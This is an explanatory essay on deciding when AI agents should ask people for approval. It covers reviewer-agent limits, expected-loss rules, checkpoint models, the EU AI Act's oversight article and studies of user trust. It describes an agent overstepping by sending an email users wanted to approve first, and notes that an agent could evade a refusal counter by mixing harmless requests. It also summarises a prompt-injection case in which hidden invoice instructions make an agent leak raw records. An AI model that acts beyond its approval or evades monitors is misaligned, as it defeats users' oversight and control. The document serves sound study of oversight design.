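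OpenAI's reviewer can see more of the context, including the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts. This would help it check where a job number came from, but also exposes it more to hostile text and the agent's own arguments.

Codex stops the agent's current turn after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last fifty it reviewed. An agent could avoid the limit of three by mixing harmless requests with bad ones, because any result other than a refusal resets the count. The limit of ten makes this harder. The user can approve a refused action for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

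Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. These figures measure the drop in interruptions but not how many harmful actions the system misses.

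OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around early August, so some of these details may have changed. In September, OpenAI still recommended ordinary approval requests as the starting point for most tasks, while Anthropic had already begun making automated review the default.

### Who should change the level?

An adaptable system lets the user change the autonomy level, while an adaptive system changes it automatically. Claude Code is adaptable when a user switches from auto mode to Manual mode, and adaptive when it brings back permission prompts after repeated blocks.

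The main advantage of adaptable systems is predictability. Someone who has told an agent to ask before sending any email knows what to expect, and can do something else in the meantime. But users have to recognise when a task has become riskier and remember to change the setting. They may also choose a loose setting for one tedious job and leave it on for months.

An adaptive system can respond when the user isn't paying attention. It might let an agent sort lecture notes freely and add an approval step when the agent opens a file of medical records. But if users don't know what triggers the extra step, they can't easily tell whether its absence means the agent is doing something safe or the software has failed to recognise a risk. Fixed limits, such as three blocks in a row, avoid some of this uncertainty because users can learn them.

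*Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes a more flexible prototype that uses an approach called responsive salience. A monitoring agent estimates how complex and risky the task is and how comfortable the user seems. When trust appears low, or the work involves sensitive data, the system makes the agent more visible by adding explanations and approval steps. The user may be notified of the change and can override it. The system returns to its earlier settings when confidence recovers or the task ends.

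Some early users appreciated the guidance, while others found the more visible settings exhausting. One wanted to see the agent's plan before it started, but found it "too annoying" to approve everything. Several didn't notice that the system was adjusting itself until the researchers told them. The article treats this as a sign that the system worked smoothly, but someone who doesn't notice that an approval step has disappeared may assume that the agent will still ask. The article doesn't report how many people took part or whether the adjustments helped them catch errors.

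Using trust as a signal is also risky because people who trust an agent too much will seem comfortable, and unless the system detects the risk in some other way, it may give them fewer checks when they need more. A safer system might add checks by itself but let only the user remove them. Auto mode partly does this, since prompts return automatically and stop only after the user approves an action. But that approval also turns auto mode back on, so a user who meant to allow only one command also gives up the prompts for the actions that follow.

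## How can the stakes of an action decide when a person is asked?

A system that adds and removes approval steps and a user who writes standing rules both need a way to decide which actions require asking a person. The usual advice, to ask more often when the stakes are higher, is sensible but too vague for a designer to decide whether to ask before a $30 purchase, or whether a likely small mistake matters more than an unlikely large one. Decision theory gives a more exact answer, but only for actions whose potential harm someone can estimate.

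### Weighing a mistake against an interruption

In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied decision theory to LookOut, a Microsoft program that guessed from the text of an email whether its reader would want to schedule a meeting. LookOut could fill in an appointment, ask the reader first, or do nothing. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, which measures how good the result would be for the user on average. For acting, this is

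expected utility of acting = P × u(act, wanted) + (1 − P) × u(act, unwanted)

Here P is the probability that the user wants the action, and each u is the value of an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculations for asking and for doing nothing have the same form.

Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete a folder of old drafts, and the outcomes have these values:

| | User wants the folder deleted | User wants to keep it |
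|---|---|---|
| Delete it permanently | 1 | 0 |
| Delete it, with a backup | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If the deletion is permanent, the agent should do nothing when P is below about 17%, ask when P is between 17% and 90%, and delete the folder without asking when P is above 90%. If there is a backup, the agent should delete the folder without asking once P reaches 50%. An agent that is 70% sure should therefore ask before a permanent deletion but go ahead when there is a backup, although the command may look the same.

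The values also depend on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and that failing to act is worse when the user is in a hurry. Questions can also be unwelcome when the user is busy. If asking is then worth only 0.8, the agent should never ask about the folder with a backup, but it should still ask about the permanent deletion when P is between 33% and 80%. LookOut let users set the values themselves or choose the two thresholds directly.

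### A rule for permission prompts

LookOut's main uncertainty was whether the user wanted help at all. With an agent, the user has usually asked for something, and the doubt is whether a particular action is the right way to do it. A simpler rule in the spirit of Horvitz's uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that the action is wrong.
- L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead.
- q is the probability that the reviewer catches a wrong action.
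- c is the cost of asking, including the interruption.

Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is c + p × (1 − q) × L, because the user pays for the interruption and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses. The prompt is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller, which means

p × q × L > c

This inequality also determines whether a user should check an agent's work. Here a designer uses it to decide whether to interrupt the user.

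Suppose there is a 2% chance that a payment is wrong, a wrong payment would lose $100, and answering a prompt takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time. If the user catches 90% of errors, the prompt saves 0.02 × 0.9 × $100 = $1.80 on average, so the agent should ask. If the user catches only 13.6%, as in one test of people answering permission prompts, the prompt saves about 27 cents, which is less than the user's time is worth.

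The payment is no safer in the second case. It still has an expected loss of $2, and a prompt would cost 50 cents but prevent only 27 cents of that loss, so the designer should look for a different safeguard. For example, if a one-hour delay let the user cancel a wrong payment and reduced the loss from $100 to $5, it would save $1.90 on average without anyone having to spot the error beforehand. This assumes that the user would notice the error within the hour, which a message from the bank might make more likely.

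Under the rule, "ask about anything over $50" can be a good policy for one person and a bad one for another. With the same error rate and cost of asking, the careful reviewer should see any payment with more than about $28 at stake, while the inattentive reviewer should see only those with more than about $184. The inattentive reviewer should see fewer prompts because each one helps them less. A clearer prompt might help more, since q depends on what the prompt shows as well as on who reads it.

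### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers sometimes refuse actions that are right. If r is the probability of this and B is the benefit lost each time, the condition becomes

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × r × B

If the chance of refusing a correct payment is 5% and each refusal loses $10, the extra term is 49 cents, which nearly doubles the cost of the prompt. Prompting the careful reviewer is still worthwhile. But when errors are rare, nearly every prompt concerns a correct action, so even a small chance of refusing correct actions can be expensive.

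The rule also treats each prompt separately, but in practice one prompt can affect the next. A user who has just approved thirty harmless file edits may read the thirty-first request less carefully. If so, each prompt lowers q for later ones, and a designer who applies the rule to each action in turn will ask too often.

The rule has a more serious problem with rare disasters. Suppose a mistake would cost $1,000,000 and a reviewer would catch it 90% of the time. If the chance of the mistake is one in a million, the prompt saves 90 cents on average and the agent should ask. If the chance is one in ten million, the prompt saves 9 cents and the agent should go ahead. Nobody can estimate an agent's error rate that precisely for an action it has rarely taken, so whether the rule tells the agent to ask depends on a guess.

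Average losses can also be the wrong basis for deciding when to ask a person. A company that makes thousands of payments can absorb an occasional $100 loss, but time saved on other tasks can't make up for a family losing its only set of photographs. The loss may also fall on somebody who gets no benefit from the agent, such as a person whose medical records it sends to the wrong address. It seems better to require approval for such actions, or forbid them, whatever the estimated error rate. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

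### When to check a long task

The expected-loss rule applies to a single action, but many tasks take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the steps after it. Checking only at the end is quick if the agent made no mistakes. If it did, the user has to find the first one and wait while the agent redoes the work that followed. Checking every step avoids this but may take longer than doing the task by hand.

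Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model of this choice based on the behaviour of the eight people in their first study. In the model, the user confirms the result, diagnoses any problem by going through the steps from the beginning, tells the agent how to correct the first mistake, and waits while it redoes the rest. The model assumes that every step is clearly right or wrong, and that an error makes all later steps wrong.

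Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Leaving out the time to explain the correction, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [D(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm the result at step j. D(m) is the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m, and R(m) is the time to redo the steps from m to j. V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step j, and V(m − 1) is that time from the last correct step before an error. Zhou and colleagues leave out the correction time because the user has to explain each correction wherever the checks are, so that time doesn't affect where to put the checks.

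The formula is recursive because the best time from one point depends on the best times from later points. Dynamic programming solves it by starting at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and working backwards. At each step, the program compares every possible place for the next check and stores the quickest, so it doesn't have to work out every complete schedule.

A task with two steps shows how this works. Let each confirmation, inspection and repeated step take one unit of time, and let the agent get each step right 90% of the time. If the user has already verified step 1, the expected time F to finish is

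F = 1 + 0.1 × (2 + F), so F ≈ 1.33

The user always spends one unit confirming step 2. In the 10% of cases where it is wrong, inspecting and redoing it takes two more units, and the user then has to confirm it again.

With a single check at the end, the expected time E for the whole task is

E = 1 + 0.1 × (3 + E) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33), so E ≈ 1.88

The 0.1 is the chance that step 1 is wrong, and the 0.09 is the chance that step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong. If the user checks both steps, it is

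E = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (2 + E), so E ≈ 2.67

The single check is quicker. But if the agent gets each step right only half the time, the same calculation gives 8.5 units for a single check and 8.0 for checking both steps. The two plans take equally long when the agent gets each step right about 62% of the time.

These figures assume that the user keeps the same plan after an error. The full model lets the user switch to the quicker plan, which reduces the slower times from 2.67 to 2.59 and from 8.5 to 8.25 but doesn't change which plan is better.

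### Testing the checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8, 12 and 16 steps. For the model, the researchers assumed that the agents got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, depending on the task. At those rates, only about a third of the tasks would finish without an error.

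Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with a single check at the end and once with checks where the model placed them. With the model's checks, tasks took 13.54% less time on average (229 seconds instead of 265). Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the model's checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end. Participants confirmed results more often with the model's checks but spent 38% less time on each confirmation, because they had fewer steps to think about each time.

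The time saved by the model's checks depended on when the agent made its mistake. The checks cut the time by about 29% for early mistakes and 2% for mistakes in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones. This is to be expected, since a late mistake leaves little work to repeat.

The average saving probably overstates what users would gain in practice, because the agents made a mistake in every pair of tasks that the researchers compared. Each participant also did one task in which the agent made no mistake, but only so that people wouldn't always expect one. When an agent makes no mistake, extra checks can only take up time. By the researchers' assumptions, agents would make no mistake in about a third of tasks, and this share should rise as agents improve. But an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would still complete only about 37% of 100-step tasks without an error, so checks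 along the way could remain useful for long tasks.

The model also assumes that users recognise every wrong step they look at (q = 1). This matters if the software learns from the user's responses, as Zhou and colleagues propose. An agent with nine successes and one failure on a kind of step would start with an estimated success rate of 90%. Another failure would lower this to 9 in 11, or 82%, and the model would tend to schedule more checks. But if the user approved the wrong step by mistake, the software would record a success and raise its estimate to 91%, and it might then ask less often. Repeated mistakes of this kind could lead it to stop asking.

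### Time is not the only cost

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model measures time but not other kinds of harm. Suppose the two steps in the example are drafting an email and sending it. If each step has a 90% chance of success, then under the model, a single check at the end is best. But the professor would already have received the email by then, so redoing the work would mean sending a second email to apologise.

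We can add this harm to the calculation. With a single check at the end, the agent sends an average of 0.22 wrong emails per task, counting its repeated attempts. Checking the draft before the agent sends it reduces this to 0.11. The extra check adds about 0.79 units of time on average, so it is worthwhile if a wrong email does more harm than losing about seven units of time. If a check takes half a minute, that is three and a half minutes, and most people would probably consider a wrong email to the professor worse than losing that much time.

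The quickest schedule can be the wrong one even when the harm is fairly small. Zhou and colleagues suggest also counting money, risk and emotional strain when measuring the burden of redoing a step. This would be an improvement, but someone would still have to quantify the harm.

### Why stakes are hard to score

A rating scale can replace estimates of losses in dollars or minutes. Liu and colleagues provide one for organisations that build their own agents. The assessor rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius" (how many people a mistake could affect). A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, so low ratings elsewhere can't cancel out a serious danger. For example, a decision-support system that handles medical records might average only 1.42 but still belong in the highest tier because its data is so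 sensitive.

This is better than averaging, but it makes each rating very important, and people may disagree about the ratings. Liu and colleagues admit that different interpretations of the scale can lead to different results. For example, they describe transaction agents as making purchases and payments, yet rate a typical one 1 for authority to act, which is the rating for agents that only read or advise. The scale gives a 3 to agents with full authority to carry out transactions. The 1 puts the typical transaction agent in the middle tier, along with a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, but a 3 would move it to the highest tier.

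The scale has another problem if it is meant for deciding how closely to supervise an agent. Autonomy is one of its twelve dimensions, and an agent that works without real-time supervision automatically goes into the highest tier. If the owner adds a human approver, the agent's rating may fall, even though a wrong payment would do just as much harm. It would be clearer to rate the possible harm first and then choose the supervision.

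An action's context can matter more than its type. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday is easy to undo on Thursday but may be expensive to undo on Saturday, although the agent clicks the same button. Liu and colleagues' scale assesses an agent at a single point in time, and they recommend repeating the assessment when the agent's abilities, tools or setting change. But the cost of cancelling the hotel booking can rise without any change to the agent.

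Users' own judgements reflect some of this context but can mislead in other ways. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants wanted frequent checks for planning a trip and only a final check for adding groceries to a cart. This makes sense if only the consequences of a mistake matter, but agents often failed at the shopping task, and participants who thought it trivial were frustrated by the errors. A good rule needs to account for both the size of a possible loss and its probability. People seem to notice the size more readily, while the checkpoint model includes the probability but leaves out most of the loss.

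### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden one

Even a perfect rating of each action can miss harm that comes from several actions together. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to check some suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows by copying the individual invoice entries into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

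This request looks acceptable because the agent has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the filename is ordinary. Only someone who knows what the user prohibited and where the file's contents came from would see the problem. A rule that treats messages to approved recipients as low-stakes would let the file through.

Hossain and colleagues propose designing the prompt around the consequence of the action instead of the action. Their prompt repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows exactly which file will go to whom. Text just above the buttons states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice entries and would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records behind this statement. The prompt doesn't label the action as a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide.

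The statement comes from a separate monitor that records what the agent does and doesn't rely on the agent's own descriptions. The monitor treats every file the agent creates as if it may contain anything from the files used to make it, so it can track sensitive information through several copies. This rule is deliberately cautious, but it treats a correct summary the same way as copied entries, because both come from the raw invoices. To tell them apart, the monitor or the reviewer needs information about whether the agent copied the entries or added them up.

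In the researchers' experiment, 80 unpaid volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them forbidden. Different groups of 20 saw different amounts of information:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
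| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The first two groups approved more forbidden requests, which is unsurprising because they didn't see the restriction that the action might violate. Real users have often written the restriction themselves and may remember it without a reminder, so the experiment could exaggerate how much the extra information would help them. But a user who gave an instruction three hours ago might well have forgotten it.

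The fairest test of the new design is the comparison with the full log, because both contained the same facts. People approved fewer forbidden requests with the new design, but after adjusting for differences between people and requests, the effect could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. The design seemed to help about as much with plainly forbidden requests as with those forbidden only because of earlier steps. For requests that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 out of 30 with either version. So there is some evidence that the design helps, but little evidence that it solves the problem that motivated it.

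The more informative prompts also led people to refuse more harmless requests, which matters because forbidden requests are usually much rarer than in the experiment. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are forbidden and people behave as they did in the study. They would refuse 9 forbidden requests and 82 harmless ones with the short description, compared with 15 and 139 with the consequence-based prompt. That is about nine more mistaken refusals for each additional forbidden request stopped. The extra refusals are worthwhile if the forbidden requests would leak financial records and the user can correct a refusal in seconds, but not if both kinds of mistake are minor. These figures are only a rough guide, because reviewers who rarely saw a forbidden request would probably refuse fewer requests of either kind.

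People don't have to make all of these decisions. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor to block actions automatically, in tests with two small language models. Without blocking, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs in which somebody had tried to mislead them. Blocking reduced this to 6 and 7. Each agent also completed 4 fewer of its 120 legitimate runs, a fairly small loss.

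The monitor relied heavily on its record of earlier steps. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on those steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed the record. When it had access to only part of the agent's activity, it detected 51. It also blocked uncertain cases, so the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate runs. This partial access would be a serious limitation if the agent used outside services that didn't report everything they did.

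Hossain and colleagues suggest that the software should block clear violations and refer uncertain cases to a person, with an explanation of what information is missing. This fits the expected-loss rule quite well, because a person adds little when software can already identify an action as forbidden, and may add more when the answer depends on what the user meant by "summary". But the person will only see the cases the software flags as uncertain, so a violation that it wrongly classifies as allowed with high confidence will go ahead without a prompt.

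### The legal version of the principle

The European Union's AI Act legally requires supervision to match the stakes. This requirement applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), include those used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It would therefore probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that sends a student's emails.

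According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, human oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The company that supplies the system must build in suitable measures, identify measures for the organisation using it to adopt, or do both. The system must also allow the people who supervise it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

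- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it gives no formula for choosing which ones to check. A company could satisfy it in different ways for different systems. For example, a person could approve each rejection of a job applicant and later review how the agent sorted the applications. This flexibility is useful because the right level of supervision varies, but companies and regulators still have the same difficulty judging stakes as everyone else.

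The law is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The organisation using such a system can't act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this disproportionate. If each reviewer independently catches an error with probability q, the probability that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − q)². Two reviewers who each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99%, but two who each catch 13.6% would catch only about 25%. Adding a second reviewer is therefore a poor substitute for having reviewers who can recognise mistakes, especially if each assumes that the other has looked carefully.

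Companies can't avoid these duties just by putting a person in charge of the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose or where people use it. Oversight is instead one of the requirements for high-risk systems. This avoids the circularity in Liu and colleagues' scale, where adding a supervisor can lower the risk rating that is supposed to determine how much supervision an agent needs.

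Article 14 does not yet apply. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product-safety laws. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The same regulation added "Agentic AI" to a list of technologies used in approving the organisations that assess high-risk systems, so the law now mentions agents explicitly, though only in an annex.

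It is also unclear how regulators will test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments with people. A checklist could confirm that a hiring agent has a stop button and that its supervisors were trained about over-reliance. To estimate q, somebody would have to give those supervisors a realistic mix of good and bad decisions and count how many bad ones they stopped.

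## How much freedom do people give agents, and for which actions?

Besides formulas and laws, studies of people's preferences and behaviour can help guide which actions need approval. Researchers have asked people what they would let an agent do and analysed records of what people allow in practice. The results don't always agree.

### Five tasks for a student's agent

In the OpenClaw study, Pochampally and colleagues at Virginia Tech had 20 students use the same agent for five tasks. The tasks differed in how private the information was, how much an error would matter and whether anyone could undo the result. After each task, the students rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5. The table shows the researchers' classification of the tasks and three of the average ratings.

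| Task | Privacy | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
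| Check which file to submit for a grade | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask first far more for the email than for any other task, and the differences are much too large to be due to chance. They also trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with any other task except planning the schedule. But the email made no significant difference to how much supervision they thought the agent needed or how much they wanted to check its result by hand. They seem mainly to have wanted a say before the message went out.

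This wish didn't come from a general dislike of agents. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 participants considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but 14 also considered it more capable, and none ruled out using it. When Pochampally and colleagues asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews of actions and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. The researchers had picked the participants from a survey of 64 students, in which only 6% preferred to delegate fully to automated systems and only 5% preferred full manual control.

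### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' complaint "delegation regret", which is dissatisfaction with an action the person did not authorise, even when the agent performed it well. One student thought it was risky to let the agent send the email unchecked, but said the agent "did a good job with the information provided".

Delegation regret differs from distrust after an error. If the email had given the professor the wrong date, the student would have had reason to doubt the agent's competence, and a more accurate agent would solve the problem. It also differs from automation surprise, a term from cockpit research for pilots' confusion when automation did something correct but unexpected. A surprised student wouldn't understand what the agent had done or why, and a clearer explanation would help. A student with delegation regret knows that the agent sent the email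 and may think it was a good one, but wanted to make the decision themselves. A preview would let them do that, but greater accuracy or a later explanation would not.

These reactions overlap. The students who found a schedule file in their folder were surprised, and one complained that the agent "failed to mention" it. The email task was also the least successful. The researchers inferred regret partly from answers to a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which prompts people to look for problems. Still, every student objected to the missing check, and 18 wanted a preview, so the question's wording probably doesn't explain much of the result.

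The email was less clearly unauthorised, because the students had been told to have the agent draft and send it. The schedule file was closer to overreach, since nobody had asked for it, but it bothered fewer people. The students apparently took "send an email" to mean that the agent should prepare everything and leave the final decision to them. An agent can therefore do exactly what it was asked to do and still go further than its user wanted.

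### Does irreversibility matter more than stakes?

The submission check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, but students felt the least need for the agent to ask first. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw trust, and that people probably withdrew it for the email because it couldn't be undone and somebody else would see it.

But they classify both tasks as irreversible, so irreversibility alone can't explain why the email and the submission check produced different reactions. A more obvious difference is that the agent sent the email but only named the file, so the comparison is between an action and a piece of advice. We can't infer from it how students would feel about an agent that submitted their coursework.

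Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ in several ways and that their experiment can't separate the effects of those differences. A better experiment would have the agent submit the assignment for every student but let only some of them replace the file until the deadline. It would also vary the order of the tasks. In this study, everyone did the email task second, so they had only seen the agent find a deadline before it wrote to a professor without warning. They had more experience with the agent by the time of the submission check. The sample is also small, and computer science students may be more comfortable with agents than most people, as the researchers suggest, or more aware of what can go wrong.

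In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) came closer to isolating reversibility with a shopping experiment. They kept the product and the shopper's request the same and changed one condition at a time, such as the price or whether the shopper could return the item. Fifteen people, including two of the researchers, imagined being the shopper and decided whether the agent should buy the item automatically, ask first or not buy it.

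Each condition changed people's decisions. People agreed most about reversibility and least about price and how well the item matched the shopper's taste. This suggests that reversibility matters separately from the amount of money at stake, but not that it matters more. The purchases were hypothetical and the panel was very small, so the results only modestly support the claim about the email.

Reversibility also wasn't enough to make people comfortable with automatic purchases. When the item suited the shopper, had a normal price and could be returned, people still withheld permission for automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements, and in 33 of those they wanted the agent to ask first. Shimizu and colleagues cite a similar result from a survey of 25,590 people, in which about 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

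### Different people, different limits

The 15 shoppers often disagreed. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shimizu and colleagues found that a simple statistical model trained on one person's decisions correctly predicted a median of about 72% of that person's other decisions. Models trained on everybody else's decisions did worse, at 30% to 68%. The shoppers seem to have had fairly consistent limits that differed from person to person, rather than answering carelessly.

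Those limits may not carry over from one kind of purchase to another. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, a model trained on clothes scored about 0.3 out of 1 on hotel bookings, roughly what guessing among the three options would achieve. A model trained on hotel bookings did equally badly on clothes.

In programming, too, the freedom people give agents varies more between people than between activities. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September about how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. The share who gave high autonomy ranged from 34% for planning to 53% for testing. But differences between activities accounted for only 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 27.6% for differences between developers.

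This seems to conflict with the students' answers, which depended heavily on the task. However, the 11 activities are all parts of making software, and they differ from one another less sharply than sending an email differs from reading a file. Another 70% of the variation is unexplained, and some of it may come from developers who have firm but different views about which activities to supervise. If one developer supervises testing closely and ignores documentation while another does the opposite, their averages for the two activities will look the same.

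The developers were also less wary than the students of letting agents interact with the outside world. Wu and colleagues asked how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. The share who did so often or very often was highest for access to the internet and outside services (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Much internet access only fetches information, so these developers might still want to read an email before it goes to a customer. But a permission prompt for "network access" can cover both fetching information and sending an email, and about a third of the developers would often approve it without close review.

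In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI system to do. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks, one from each area of life. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than health or professional ones. People who trusted the agent more, or had already used AI for the task, wanted more automation, and those who feared their lives would become less fulfilling wanted less. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other factors.

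Communication ranked very high in the survey, even though sending an email was the task the students most wanted to control. These findings are compatible because the survey question was about how much of the work the AI should do, not who decides when it is finished. Somebody can want an agent to write nearly all of an email and still want to send it themselves.

Wheeler and colleagues say that people often wanted this kind of arrangement, with the AI doing much of the work and a person keeping the final say, but the evidence that people wanted the final say is weaker than this suggests. When people described in their own words how the AI should do a task, 48% asked it to carry out the task itself or produce the finished result, and only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override its work. Some of the others may have taken that right for granted. People may also not think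 to ask for an approval step until they have seen an agent act without one, as the students just had.

### What people allow in practice

Developers tend to describe themselves as cautious with agents. In Stack Overflow's April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Usage records show how much freedom people give agents in practice.

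*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) provides the most detailed records. It covers Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without any permission prompts, in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

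Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

These figures compare people with different amounts of experience, so they don't show that any particular person changed. They cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had to average about five a day. People who use the agent that much are unusually keen, and those who lost patience or had a bad experience with it had probably left. Some newcomers may also have kept the prompts only because they were the default.

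With the other companies' agents, people were involved in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, and because experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also set them harder tasks. Complex tasks aren't always high-stakes, so people weren't necessarily less careful where mistakes could do the most harm.

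Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. It is also a share of actions, not of tasks. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the probability that a task with 50 actions included at least one would be

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33

The real figure is probably lower because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain tasks, but 0.8% does not mean that users almost never face one. Also, nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. An agent that handles customer complaints would presumably take more actions that nobody can undo.

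A Claude model made all these classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading most of the underlying records. In their checks, the model was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The 87% and 67% are therefore upper limits on the involvement visible in the records. People could also have reviewed actions later without the records showing it. Some of the most alarming actions were probably security tests, which the model couldn't reliably tell from real actions.

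### When the agent stops itself

Users aren't the only ones who limit an agent's freedom. In Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had the model sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by their causes, and these were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
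|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or supply technical context | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get a password or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

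Most of the agent's stops were about how to do the task, and only about one in nine was a request for approval. The agent stopped more often on harder tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has some awareness of its own uncertainty. This is reasonable, but the counts don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments or asked things it could have found out for itself.

### Better supervision or complacency?

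Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Other research on developers makes this plausible. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that oversight begins when people configure the agent and plan the work, and continues as they verify the results, so someone who turns off approval prompts may still be supervising. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and another 2 preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

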